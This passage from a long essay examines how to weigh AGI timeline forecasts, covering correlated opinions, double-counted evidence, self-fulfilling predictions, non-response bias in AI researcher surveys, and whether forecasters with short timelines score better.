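We can allow for this by working out how many independent opinions would be as informative as the group. Suppose n people each make an estimate, their errors have the same variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The error in their average has a variance of

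σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent estimates would have an error variance of σ² / m. If we set the two equal, we get

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the effective number of opinions. If ρ is 0.2, 40 people count as 40 / 8.8, or about 4.5.

One way to apply this to the poll is to shrink the majority in the same proportion. The 24 believers outnumber the others by 8, which shrinks to 8 × 4.5 / 40, or about 0.9. This multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the power of 0.9, or about 1.45, and raises the probability from 30% to only 38%. The result is approximate because the formula was designed for numerical estimates, not yes-or-no answers.

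| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Effective number of opinions | Probability after the poll |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 13.6 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 33% |

Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice in a group of this size, removes most of the increase. The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and the actual correlation among AI forecasters could be higher or lower.

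Asking more people from the same group hardly helps. With ρ at 0.2, a 41st person adds about a hundredth of an independent opinion, and no number of people would count as more than five. One equally well-informed person whose errors were unrelated to the group's would add a whole opinion. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found more generally that there is often a remarkably low limit to what dependent sources can tell us.

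If you don't know how correlated your sources are, you could choose the strategy that does best in the worst case. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) shows that when there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, this strategy uses only one source. That approach is probably too cautious for most readers of AI forecasts, who usually know something about where the opinions came from.

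A group with a low effective number can still be right. The dozen people who repeated Hassabis's prediction counted as one opinion, but it was a good one. If an expert were ten times as likely to make a forecast when it was true as when it was false, that forecast alone would raise a 30% probability to 81%.

### Hiring, spending and resignations

One way to judge whether an action is new evidence for a forecast is to ask whether people with the same beliefs would have done the same thing if they were wrong, and they usually would have. A Bloomberg interviewer noted that OpenAI recruited top researchers in its early days, often while offering much less money than its competitors. Those researchers probably believed in the project, but they would have joined just as readily if, unknown to them, AGI had been 50 years away.

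Joining an AI company may now be weaker evidence even of what the recruit believes. The staffing company Virtual Employee describes AI companies competing for researchers with nine-figure offers, which someone might accept even if they didn't expect AGI until 2060.

Virtual Employee also cites a Reuters report from February 2026 that the largest technology companies expected to spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure in a single year. This shows that they expect strong demand for AI, but they could make money from systems that fall well short of AGI. They may also be spending because their competitors are. If spending on this scale were 90% likely with AGI five years away and 75% likely otherwise, seeing it would raise a 30% probability that AGI is five years away to 34%.

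Resignations are even harder to interpret. Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI was good evidence that he distrusted the company, but people also leave because they are bored, have a better offer or think progress has been disappointing. Journalists are more likely to write about an employee who leaves with a warning. A reader who sees five such stories doesn't know how many people left quietly, or how many saw the same research and stayed.

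All three kinds of action can be new evidence if they reflect information that the public doesn't have. If a company doubled its spending just after testing an unreleased model, or several people who had seen the results resigned in the same week, outsiders could reasonably suspect that the model was unusually capable. The underlying evidence would be the model's results, so if the company later published them, a reader who had already changed their forecast because of the resignations shouldn't change it again by the full amount.

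### Actions that seem to count against the forecast

Sceptics can double-count too. They sometimes argue that if AGI were close, far more leading scientists would have switched to working on it. Most scientists who haven't done so probably don't expect AGI soon. If you have already seen their answers in a survey, treating their career choices as further evidence counts the same opinions twice. Others may expect AGI soon but prefer their own subject, or lack skills an AI company could use.

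Other sceptics point out that people with short timelines still pay into pensions and live much like everyone else. As the pension calculation showed, this behaviour can be consistent with a short timeline. Even if it proved that a forecaster was insincere, it would only be a reason to ignore that forecast. In the researcher example, a reader who had raised their estimate from 30% to 39% should return to 30%, not drop to 20%.

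Falling share prices raise a similar problem. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an essay by someone who expects a crash, suggests that a crash might make imminent AGI seem less credible. A crash would be relevant if investors sold because AI had stopped improving. But they might also sell because interest rates had risen or because funds had borrowed too much, and neither would be much evidence about when AGI will arrive.

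### Falling computer science enrolment

Students' choices can be just as ambiguous. Undergraduate enrolment in computer science at four-year US institutions fell by 8.1% in fall 2025, to about 606,000, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master's dips 3.7%* (2026) reports a further fall of 12.4% in 2026, based on preliminary data from 46% of institutions. These declines don't establish that young people expect AI to replace programmers, or that such an expectation would be right.

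AI has probably put some students off computer science. Rembert, in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*, reports that companies have eliminated many entry-level coding roles. But the fall in enrolment has other explanations too. According to The Korea Times' *As coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026), the number of recent computer science and computer engineering graduates tripled in a decade to about 362,000 in 2024, while advertised software jobs peaked in early 2022. That was months before ChatGPT came out, so AI chatbots can't have started the decline in advertised jobs.

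Some students have also moved to closely related subjects. Jacobs reports in *Computer science enrollment falls across the University of California* that enrollment fell 6% across the system in 2025 and 9% over two years, the first sustained decline since the dot-com crash. The exception was San Diego, which had introduced a degree in AI that attracted about one in five applications to its computer science department.

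*As Headwinds Abound, College Enrollment Ticked Up This Fall* pointed out in 2025 that the Clearinghouse's data doesn't explain students' choices. Engineering and health degrees both grew by over 6% in 2026, which suggests that students are worried about programming jobs in particular. Someone who expected AI to do most expert work within five years would have less reason to switch to engineering.

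If enrolment had risen instead, people could have said that students were choosing computer science because they expected AI to transform the economy. Since people could read either a rise or a fall as support for the forecast, the trend is weak evidence for it. Students who do avoid programming because of AI may also have got the idea from the same forecasts that their choices seem to confirm.

The decline could still affect future surveys. If students who expect AI to replace programmers avoid computer science, those who still enroll will tend to have longer timelines. If they choose AI degrees instead, AI researchers' timelines may become even shorter.

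### How a forecast can change the date

Believers' actions are evidence of what they believe, but they can also affect how soon AGI arrives. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) asks whether this year's change in timelines came from evidence or from another cycle of self-perpetuating hype. Both could be involved, because hype can attract funding for real research.

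Predictions about powerful AI have helped bring money and people into the field. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky, who at first wanted to speed up AI, inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with the investor Peter Thiel. More recently, Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within about three months, according to *Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder* (Dyos, 2025).

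Suppose AGI requires 100 units of research and the field completes 5 units a year, so AGI is 20 years away. A well-known forecaster predicts it in 10 years, which attracts more money and researchers. If this doubles the pace, the forecast comes true. But new researchers may duplicate each other's work. If the pace rises by only half, to 7.5 units a year, AGI arrives in about 13 years. The forecast then brought AGI almost 7 years closer but was still about 3 years too early.

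Double counting is a separate problem. Data centres can speed up AI research even if the people who paid for them were wrong about AGI, so it makes sense for forecasters to consider them. But many forecasts already assume that spending on computing power will keep growing. If you move the date in one of these forecasts closer because companies are building data centres, you count the data centres twice.

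### Moore's law

The best-known precedent is Moore's law. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to about every two years. Flamm (2004) suggests in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* that the law became a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism" through the 1980s. Each company expected its competitors to release new chips on schedule, so it had to keep to the schedule too.

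In the 1990s, the semiconductor industry began publishing roadmaps that set out which technologies it would need and when. New generations of manufacturing technology, which had been arriving every three years, began arriving every two. Flamm thinks it may be impossible to tell how much of the speedup came from better coordination and how much from suppliers believing the announced dates. Competition from Korea and Taiwan was also growing at the time.

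Moore's law was less accurate than its record suggests. Mollick (2006) shows that people revised it as the industry changed, which made several different predictions look like a single accurate one. Moore doubted that anyone was planning a business around his 1975 version. Mollick attributes much of the later steady pace to Japanese competition. When most American companies were late with a new generation of memory chips, Japanese companies released theirs on time and took the market.

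Expectations may also have mattered less than they seem to. Bits&Chips describes the view that exponential improvement comes from the technology itself, since solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing have improved in a similar way. Published schedules didn't always control the pace of chips. The 1999 roadmap called for a return to a slower cycle, but the next generation arrived after just two years.

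An AGI forecast is probably less self-fulfilling than Moore's law was. Chip companies knew what the next step was and could divide up the work. AI companies don't agree on what AGI is or what it would take to build it, so they can't plan around a date in the same way. A forecast can still attract money, but the money won't help much if the missing ideas are hard to find.

### Warnings that change the outcome

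A warning can make its own forecast wrong. Suppose a researcher correctly calculates that AGI is 20 years away at the current pace of research and warns that it will be dangerous. Governments respond with strict limits that halve that pace, so AGI takes 40 years. After 20 years, people may call the researcher alarmist, although the forecast would have been right without the limits.

Warnings about AGI can also lead people to build it. Windows Central reports Kokotajlo's claim that Elon Musk, Altman and Sutskever founded OpenAI because they feared that Hassabis could use AGI to become a dictator, and that some people later split off to form Anthropic. This is one person's explanation of other people's motives, but if he is right, worries about who would control AGI helped create two more companies trying to build it.

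Forecasters can make their predictions easier to judge by giving two dates, one that assumes no new restrictions and one that assumes the restrictions they are calling for. If governments adopt those restrictions, readers can compare what happens with the second date.

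## Checking who was invited to a survey and who answered

Resignations, investments and public warnings come from people who chose to act. A survey can also include people who would never quit a job over AI or talk to a journalist about it, if they are invited and answer.

You can check a survey by looking at each stage where it loses people: who was on the list, what the invitation told them, what they got for answering, how many replied, how many gave up partway, and how those who replied differ from those who didn't. AI Impacts' 2023 survey is a good one to practise on because its team published details of every stage. AI Impacts has since published its 2024 results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which put the HLMI date five years earlier than the 2023 survey did.

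### From the list to the answers

A survey's sampling frame is the list of people it could invite. For the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the frame was everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. It received 2,778 responses, which is 15% of the working addresses and about 13% of the names.

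This list covers people who publish AI research, many of them fairly new to it. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years. The list leaves out economists, professional forecasters and company researchers who don't publish. Its main strength is that people's opinions about AGI didn't directly affect whether they were included.

The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, which made it harder for people to accept or refuse because of what they believed. But it also named some of the organisers and linked to their earlier surveys, which had attracted a lot of press coverage, so some people could have guessed what the survey would ask.

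Müller and Bostrom were much more open in their 2012–13 survey. Their invitation letter, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* and asked people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, was the keynote speaker who refused to answer such a "biased questionnaire". He might have started a survey with a vaguer invitation, but he might also have quit at the first question about machine intelligence.

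To test whether payment raised response rates, AI Impacts offered $50 to a random 5% of the people on its list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes. Payment gives people a reason to answer even if they don't care about the subject, which should reduce the influence of their opinions on who responds. It may also increase the share of junior researchers, because $50 matters more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer.

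In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them left without answering anything. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Only 1,714 people's answers went into the HLMI date, mainly because the team showed each question to a random subset of people to keep the survey short.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, lost many more people at this stage. In 2019 they invited 2,652 authors from two conferences, and 524 (20%) responded. But 214 of the 524 didn't answer the forecasting questions, possibly in part because a technical error had left some questions out of some questionnaires. After a few other exclusions, the forecasts came from 296 people, or 11% of those invited, which is the rate that matters for a timeline.

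Organisers can also leave sceptics out after the survey closes. Müller and Bostrom let people tick "never" instead of giving a year, and 28 of their 170 respondents did so when asked when HLMI would be 90% likely. The published median of 2075 excludes those 28, so it describes only people who thought HLMI would eventually become that likely. AI Impacts counted "never" as 100 million years in 2023, so people who gave that answer still counted as later than the median.

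### What a response rate can tell you

When AI Impacts posted the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic objected to the 15% response rate. The medical journal JAMA asks for more than 60%, and the BMJ for more than 65%. The survey team replied that 15% is fairly normal for this kind of survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, and about 10% for those sent to more than 20,000 people. But a survey with a normal response rate can still be badly biased.

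The bias depends on the response rate and on how closely people's beliefs are related to whether they answer. The formula for entering a field also works for answering a survey. Suppose the people on a list typically expect AGI in 30 years, with the same spread of opinion as before (σ = 0.8). If 15% respond and the correlation between expecting AGI early and responding is 0.1, the respondents' typical forecast is 26.5 years. If 60% respond but the correlation is 0.3, their typical forecast is 25.7 years, a slightly larger error despite four times the response rate.

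The journals' rule still makes sense when nobody knows the correlation, because a high response rate limits how much nonresponse can skew the results. With a correlation of 0.3 and only 15% responding, the typical forecast would be 20.7 years.

### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

To see whom it had missed, the 2023 team looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents.

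| Group | How often they took part | Their HLMI dates |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | No significant difference reported |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | No significant difference reported |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited | No significant difference by citation count |
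| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited | 11 years earlier among those with an Asian undergraduate degree |

The last row suggests that the survey's date is slightly too late, because the survey under-represents people who tend to give early dates. Zhang and colleagues found a similar regional gap in 2019, when researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with degrees from North America. Their respondents were also less cited than non-respondents and more likely to work in universities.

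The finding about citations is weak because it rests on 229 people split into four groups, so only a large difference would have shown up. People who look identical in public records can also disagree about AI. Two professors of the same age, in the same department and with the same number of citations may expect AGI to arrive decades apart, and the one who finds the subject silly may be the one who doesn't answer the survey.

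The only direct way to find out whether non-respondents would have answered differently is to get some of them to answer. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents, 11 from a conference on the philosophy of AI and 17 from a list of highly cited AI researchers, and got three answers. The one from the conference gave a date 55 years later than the conference group's median, while the two highly cited researchers gave dates typically 25 years earlier than their group's median.

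The forum critic suggested inviting a random 4,000 researchers and paying each respondent $100, instead of spending about $138,000 to pay a larger group $50 each. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replied that her team had tried $100 the year before and that it had, if anything, lowered the response rate. The critic found this hard to believe. A smaller sample could still help if the organisers used the savings to follow up with each person by phone.

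### Grace's defence

The critic mainly worried that many AI researchers aren't concerned about AI risk and that these researchers may have ignored the survey. Part of the evidence was the impressions of two computer science professors, one of whom said the results didn't match what colleagues thought. Grace asked why such impressions should be less biased than the survey. The question is fair, since people choose which colleagues they talk to about AI, but it doesn't show that the survey is unbiased.

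Grace gives a fuller defence in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025. She notes that very few people left the survey when they reached the questions about extinction, so it would be surprising if many had declined to take it because they guessed those questions were there. She accepts that AI safety researchers are probably over-represented, and a handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so dedicated safety researchers can't have been a large share.

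Her strongest check uses only the respondents who had thought about those impacts "a little" or "very little". Their median probability of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to promote their view of it, so campaigners probably don't explain the 5%.

This check covers extinction risk, not dates. The 2023 team published HLMI dates by region, time in the field and citation count, but it split only the answers about outcomes and extinction by how much people had thought about the subject. Even those splits are hard to use, because two of the tables conflict if they describe the same people. In one, 71% of the people who had thought most about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, while in the other the median for people who had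 "thought more" is 5%. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could run Grace's check on the dates.

Only 7.6% of respondents had thought a great deal about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) might arrive. This is some evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, but it also means that most of the forecasts came from people who had given the question limited thought.

The check also cannot recover the views of people who refused to take part. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll that suggested around 10% of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions, though she doubts the figure is that high.

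### How far non-response could move the date

We can estimate how much these problems would change the forecast date. Adamczewski reports that, among respondents who gave a year for each probability, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, and the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years. That range implies a standard deviation of about 0.95 on a logarithmic scale, somewhat larger than the 0.8 assumed in the model of entry.

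Suppose people who expected HLMI within 20 years were 1.5 times as likely to respond as everyone else. They make up half of the respondents, but their share of everyone invited would be only

0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5 × 0.5) = 0.4

So 40% of the people invited would expect HLMI within 20 years, and the median for the whole list would be about 24 years. The table gives the results under this assumption and four others, using the spread of 0.95.

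| Assumption | Median for everyone invited |
|---|---|
| Respondents represent everyone invited | 20 years |
| The 7.6% who had thought most about timing all gave early dates and shouldn't count | 22 years |
| A tenth of non-respondents refused because they expect HLMI late | 22 years |
| People who expect HLMI early were 1.5 times as likely to respond | 24 years |
| People who expect HLMI early were 3 times as likely to respond | 30 years |

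The factors of 1.5 and 3 come from an exchange on the forum about extinction risk. A reader defending the survey pointed out that concerned researchers would have to be about three times as likely to respond for a true figure of 20% to appear as 40%. The reader thought this implausible because response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of only about 1.5 at most, and the invitation didn't reveal the subject. I mostly agree, but the demographic gaps don't set an upper limit, because someone's opinion of AI forecasting could affect their willingness to answer a survey about AI more than their gender or employer does.

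Non-response probably moves the forecast date by a few years, unless it was much more closely tied to opinion than anything the team could measure was.

### Wording can matter more than who answered

In 2023, half of the respondents gave the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. The organisers assigned the formats at random, so selection can't explain the gap. The choice of format doubled the expected wait, a larger change than the most extreme assumption in the table produces. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in 2019, when people who gave years had timelines 57% shorter than people who gave probabilities.

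The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is even larger. The 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to do every task (HLMI) by 2047, but didn't expect every occupation to be fully automatable until 2116. It isn't obvious what would be left of any occupation to automate once machines could do every task.

Other differences between the two sets of questions may have contributed to the gap. Before people forecast full automation, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first may lead people to give a later date. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

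The question format also affected forecasts about occupations. People who gave years had a median forecast of 70 years until a 50% chance of full automation, while those who gave probabilities had a median forecast of a 10% chance within 50 years.

Adamczewski treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two ways of asking about the same event and combines the answers with equal weight. He also uses the median of people's probabilities, where the survey team used the mean. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. His 50% date is 26 years later than the survey's best-known one, though both come from the same respondents. Anyone who thinks automating every task and every occupation are different events should quote a separate date for each.

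Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of its two dates, one for tasks and one for occupations. Six reported only the date for tasks, and one reported both. This is another selection effect, which occurs after the survey is over. People who know the survey only from such articles will mostly have seen the date for tasks, which is the earlier of the two.

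Changes between surveys are more reliable than the dates themselves, because a steady error mostly cancels out when the questions and the kind of people surveyed stay the same. The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts recruited from six publication venues in 2023, up from two, but authors from the original two gave almost the same HLMI date as the rest, so the added venues don't explain the change.

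Surveying the same people again can show more directly whether individuals changed their forecasts. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues contacted all 352 respondents from the 2016 AI Impacts survey again, and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. The combined HLMI date for those 49 moved from 2062 to 2076, while the dates from the two full surveys were 2058 and 2060. With so few people, the 14-year shift could easily be chance. The 49 were also selected for their willingness to answer twice, and this kind of selection can build up in any panel that answers repeatedly, including LEAP.

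### When the organisers choose the group

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the group most likely to respond gave the earliest dates. Müller and Bostrom invited participants in two sets of conferences, members of a Greek AI association and 100 highly cited AI researchers. Of the people who had attended the conferences on AGI, 65% responded, compared with 10% of the Greek association. The AGI group therefore supplied 42% of the answers, although it made up only 20% of the people invited. Its members had met the organisers at those conferences and were committed to the idea that AI research should aim at general intelligence.

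The overall median for HLMI was 2040, the same as the AGI group's. The other three groups' medians were 2048, 2050 and 2050. If the Greek researchers had responded at the same rate as the AGI group, the overall median would probably have been later.

In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees when there would be a 50% chance of AGI. They defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Among the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers, the median was 2033, and the middle half of answers fell between 2031 and 2036.

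One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays by prominent members of the same circle, and then presented their agreement as the view of the field's leaders. An organiser accepted that a summit on existential risk selects for certain views, but thought many people had answered the survey before reading the essays. Another critic listed groups that the summit might under-represent, such as campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought that about half of the listed groups were decently represented.

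A higher response rate would not have answered the objection, because most of the missing people were never invited. The survey is still useful evidence of what these leaders expect, which matters because, for example, they decide which safety projects receive money. But it is much weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive.

| Survey | Whom the organisers invited | Responses | Median or combined 50% date |
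|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Conference participants, a Greek AI association, highly cited researchers | 170 (31%) | 2040 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at two conferences | 524 (20%) | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Authors at six venues | 1,580 analysed (about 10% responded) | 2042 |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | People attending one summit | 59 | 2033 |

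The surveys used different definitions in different years, so their forecast dates aren't directly comparable. If I had to choose one to represent AI researchers in general, I would choose an AI Impacts survey over Müller and Bostrom's. The AI Impacts surveys had lower response rates, but their invitation lists didn't depend on who attended the organisers' conferences.

### What a perfect response rate would miss

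Even if all 21,800 authors on the 2023 list had replied, thought carefully and answered honestly, we would know only what published AI researchers expected. We would not know whether people who expected AI to progress slowly had already gone into other fields. In the main example of sorting, informed people in general typically expected AGI in 30 years, but those who entered the field typically expected it in 15, so a survey of the field would give an answer of 15 years even if everyone responded.

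Comparing respondents with non-respondents can't detect the surplus of optimists that Sarma and colleagues warn about, because people in both groups chose to work on AI.

The 2023 survey contains a little evidence about whether researchers who expect slow progress leave AI. If they keep leaving, those who have stayed longest should give earlier dates than newcomers. The survey found no significant difference by time in the field, though with only 36 to 65 people in each group it could have missed a moderate one. The comparison also can't show whether people's expectations affected who joined the field, since the newcomers had chosen AI too. Measuring that would require surveying people who understood AI well enough to work on it but chose something else, and a list of AI authors leaves most of them out.

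## Telling selection apart from expertise

People who work on AGI expect it sooner than people who work on other kinds of AI. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) compares the two groups' forecasts in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of public predictions. Among predictions made since 2000, the AGI researchers' median was 18 years earlier than the other AI researchers'. The sample included only 13 AGI researchers, 11 of whom gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher. A colleague of Grace's had sorted the forecasters into groups using his knowledge of the field and a little searching. He probably knew some of their dates already, which could have widened the gap.

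Either self-selection or expertise could explain this gap. Grace also suggested that AGI researchers may be too optimistic about their own project, as people often are about how long their work will take. Grace found it hard to imagine that self-selection had no effect, but couldn't tell how large it was.

Grace concluded that overoptimism, selection and expertise would all give similar curves for the share of each group that expects human-level AI by each date, and that all three roughly fit the data. The curves would be similar even though each explanation affects the dates differently. Overoptimism might halve everyone's expected wait. Selection would make the AGI researchers look like the members of the other group who predict the earliest dates. Expertise might produce dates that nobody else predicts, or a narrower range.

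The model of entry shows how similar the curves can be. In its main example, about 86% of entrants expect AGI earlier than the typical non-entrant. If there were no selection, but working on AGI made people halve their forecasts, the figure would be about 81%. In a group of 13, that is a difference between 11 people and 10 or 11. The curve would be the same if people had halved their forecasts because they had learned something important. Selection also narrows the spread of forecasts slightly, while halving them all doesn't, but detecting that difference would take around 300 people in each group.

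### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are easier to separate if you can follow people over time and score some of their forecasts:

| Explanation | Before joining | After joining | After leaving | On questions with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | Already differ from other people | No further change | No change | No better than others |
| Role effect | Same as other people | Move toward what the role rewards | May move back | No better, perhaps worse |
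| Expertise gained at work | Same as other people | Move toward what the evidence supports | Keep what they learned | Better than others |

Selection, expertise and peer influence can all shape the same person's forecast. A researcher might join an AI company because she expects AGI in 15 years, learn things there that justify shortening her forecast to 12, and say 10 because her colleagues do.

People can also have expertise before they join the field. If some students correctly saw that AI would progress quickly and went into the field for that reason, their forecasts would differ from other students' beforehand and also score better. Finding that a gap existed before people joined therefore shows where it came from, but forecast scores are needed to show whether the group is wrong.

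Forecasts that people make after leaving a company are harder to interpret than the table suggests. An employee who was exaggerating for the company's benefit can stop when she leaves, but one who came to believe the exaggeration may go on believing it. Former employees may also still own shares. Some people leave because they have changed their minds, so if they then predict later dates, the job's influence would seem to be wearing off even if it had never affected their forecasts.

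### Do people with short timelines forecast better?

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but we can score the same people's short-term forecasts. The publication AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress during 2025, and recruited most of the 421 participants through X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, they were mainly junior people with short timelines. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040.

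| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
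| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The group was close on two of the five tests of ability, too high on one and too low on two. It also badly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern.

Epoch AI then split the forecasters by timeline and compared their scores on the five tests. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny. If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

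People with short timelines scored neither higher nor lower than people with later ones. They should have scored higher if their timelines came from understanding AI better, and lower if they came from being too excited about AI, since they also tended to predict faster progress on the tests. But about four in five of the people in the "later" group still expected HLMI by 2040, so the survey mostly compared short timelines with slightly longer ones. It provides very little evidence about people who think AGI is 50 years away, because hardly any took part.

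Some people with very short timelines have forecast AI progress well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, who all work for the organisation behind *AI 2027*, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, all in the top tenth. As a critic would expect, each overestimated progress on the benchmark he predicted worst, which was SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and RE-Bench for the other two. The ranking includes only staff who agreed to share their names, so it doesn't show how the organisation's forecasters did on average. A colleague also chose the scoring method, though he kept his own name off the leaderboard for that reason.

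### Experts who expected too little

Groups with longer timelines have tended to underestimate progress on similar tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the LEAP panel's predictions of the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

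That was five years of expected progress in a few weeks, though the score depends on very few problems. One reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 out of 15. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but between them they had covered three different problems. The Forecasting Research Institute had found similar underestimates in an earlier study, in which subject experts and superforecasters expected too little progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

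The surprise was much bigger in mathematics. Researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey typically expected AI to need more than two decades to solve long-standing open problems, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which a mathematics institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In 2026, the blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196*, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis.

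LEAP's panel can be scored on this too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) recorded the probability that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public gave to AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Their answers could show whether any of these groups anticipated the result.

A fair test of expertise needs many questions, including some where progress was slower than people expected, because one surprise can't show whether a forecaster is knowledgeable or just optimistic. Someone who gives a 90% chance to every dramatic prediction about AI would score very well on the Riemann hypothesis question without knowing any mathematics, but would have done badly on the AI Digest question about public concern.

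### The LEAP panel's second answers

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which 7 is the technology of a decade, like credit cards, 8 is the technology of a century, like electricity, and 9 is the technology of a millennium, like agriculture. A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

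| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About 74% of people stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. But the gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, mainly because the superforecasters moved up. Expertise could explain this if the experts had noticed something in 2025 that was obvious to everyone by 2026. The superforecasters could also have moved because they read the experts' published forecasts.

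In the 2026 round, the LEAP panel also forecast AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would exist before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters, who come from outside the field, gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier median date of 2047. A strong effect of self-selection into AI should have produced the opposite order, with the experts giving earlier dates. LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers, though, so the result is weak evidence about people who work on AGI itself.

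The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. This is some evidence against the idea that people's roles strongly affect their forecasts, since these groups have very different employers. But "industry" covers far more than the companies trying to build AGI, and the organisers chose the panel, so its industry members may not be typical.

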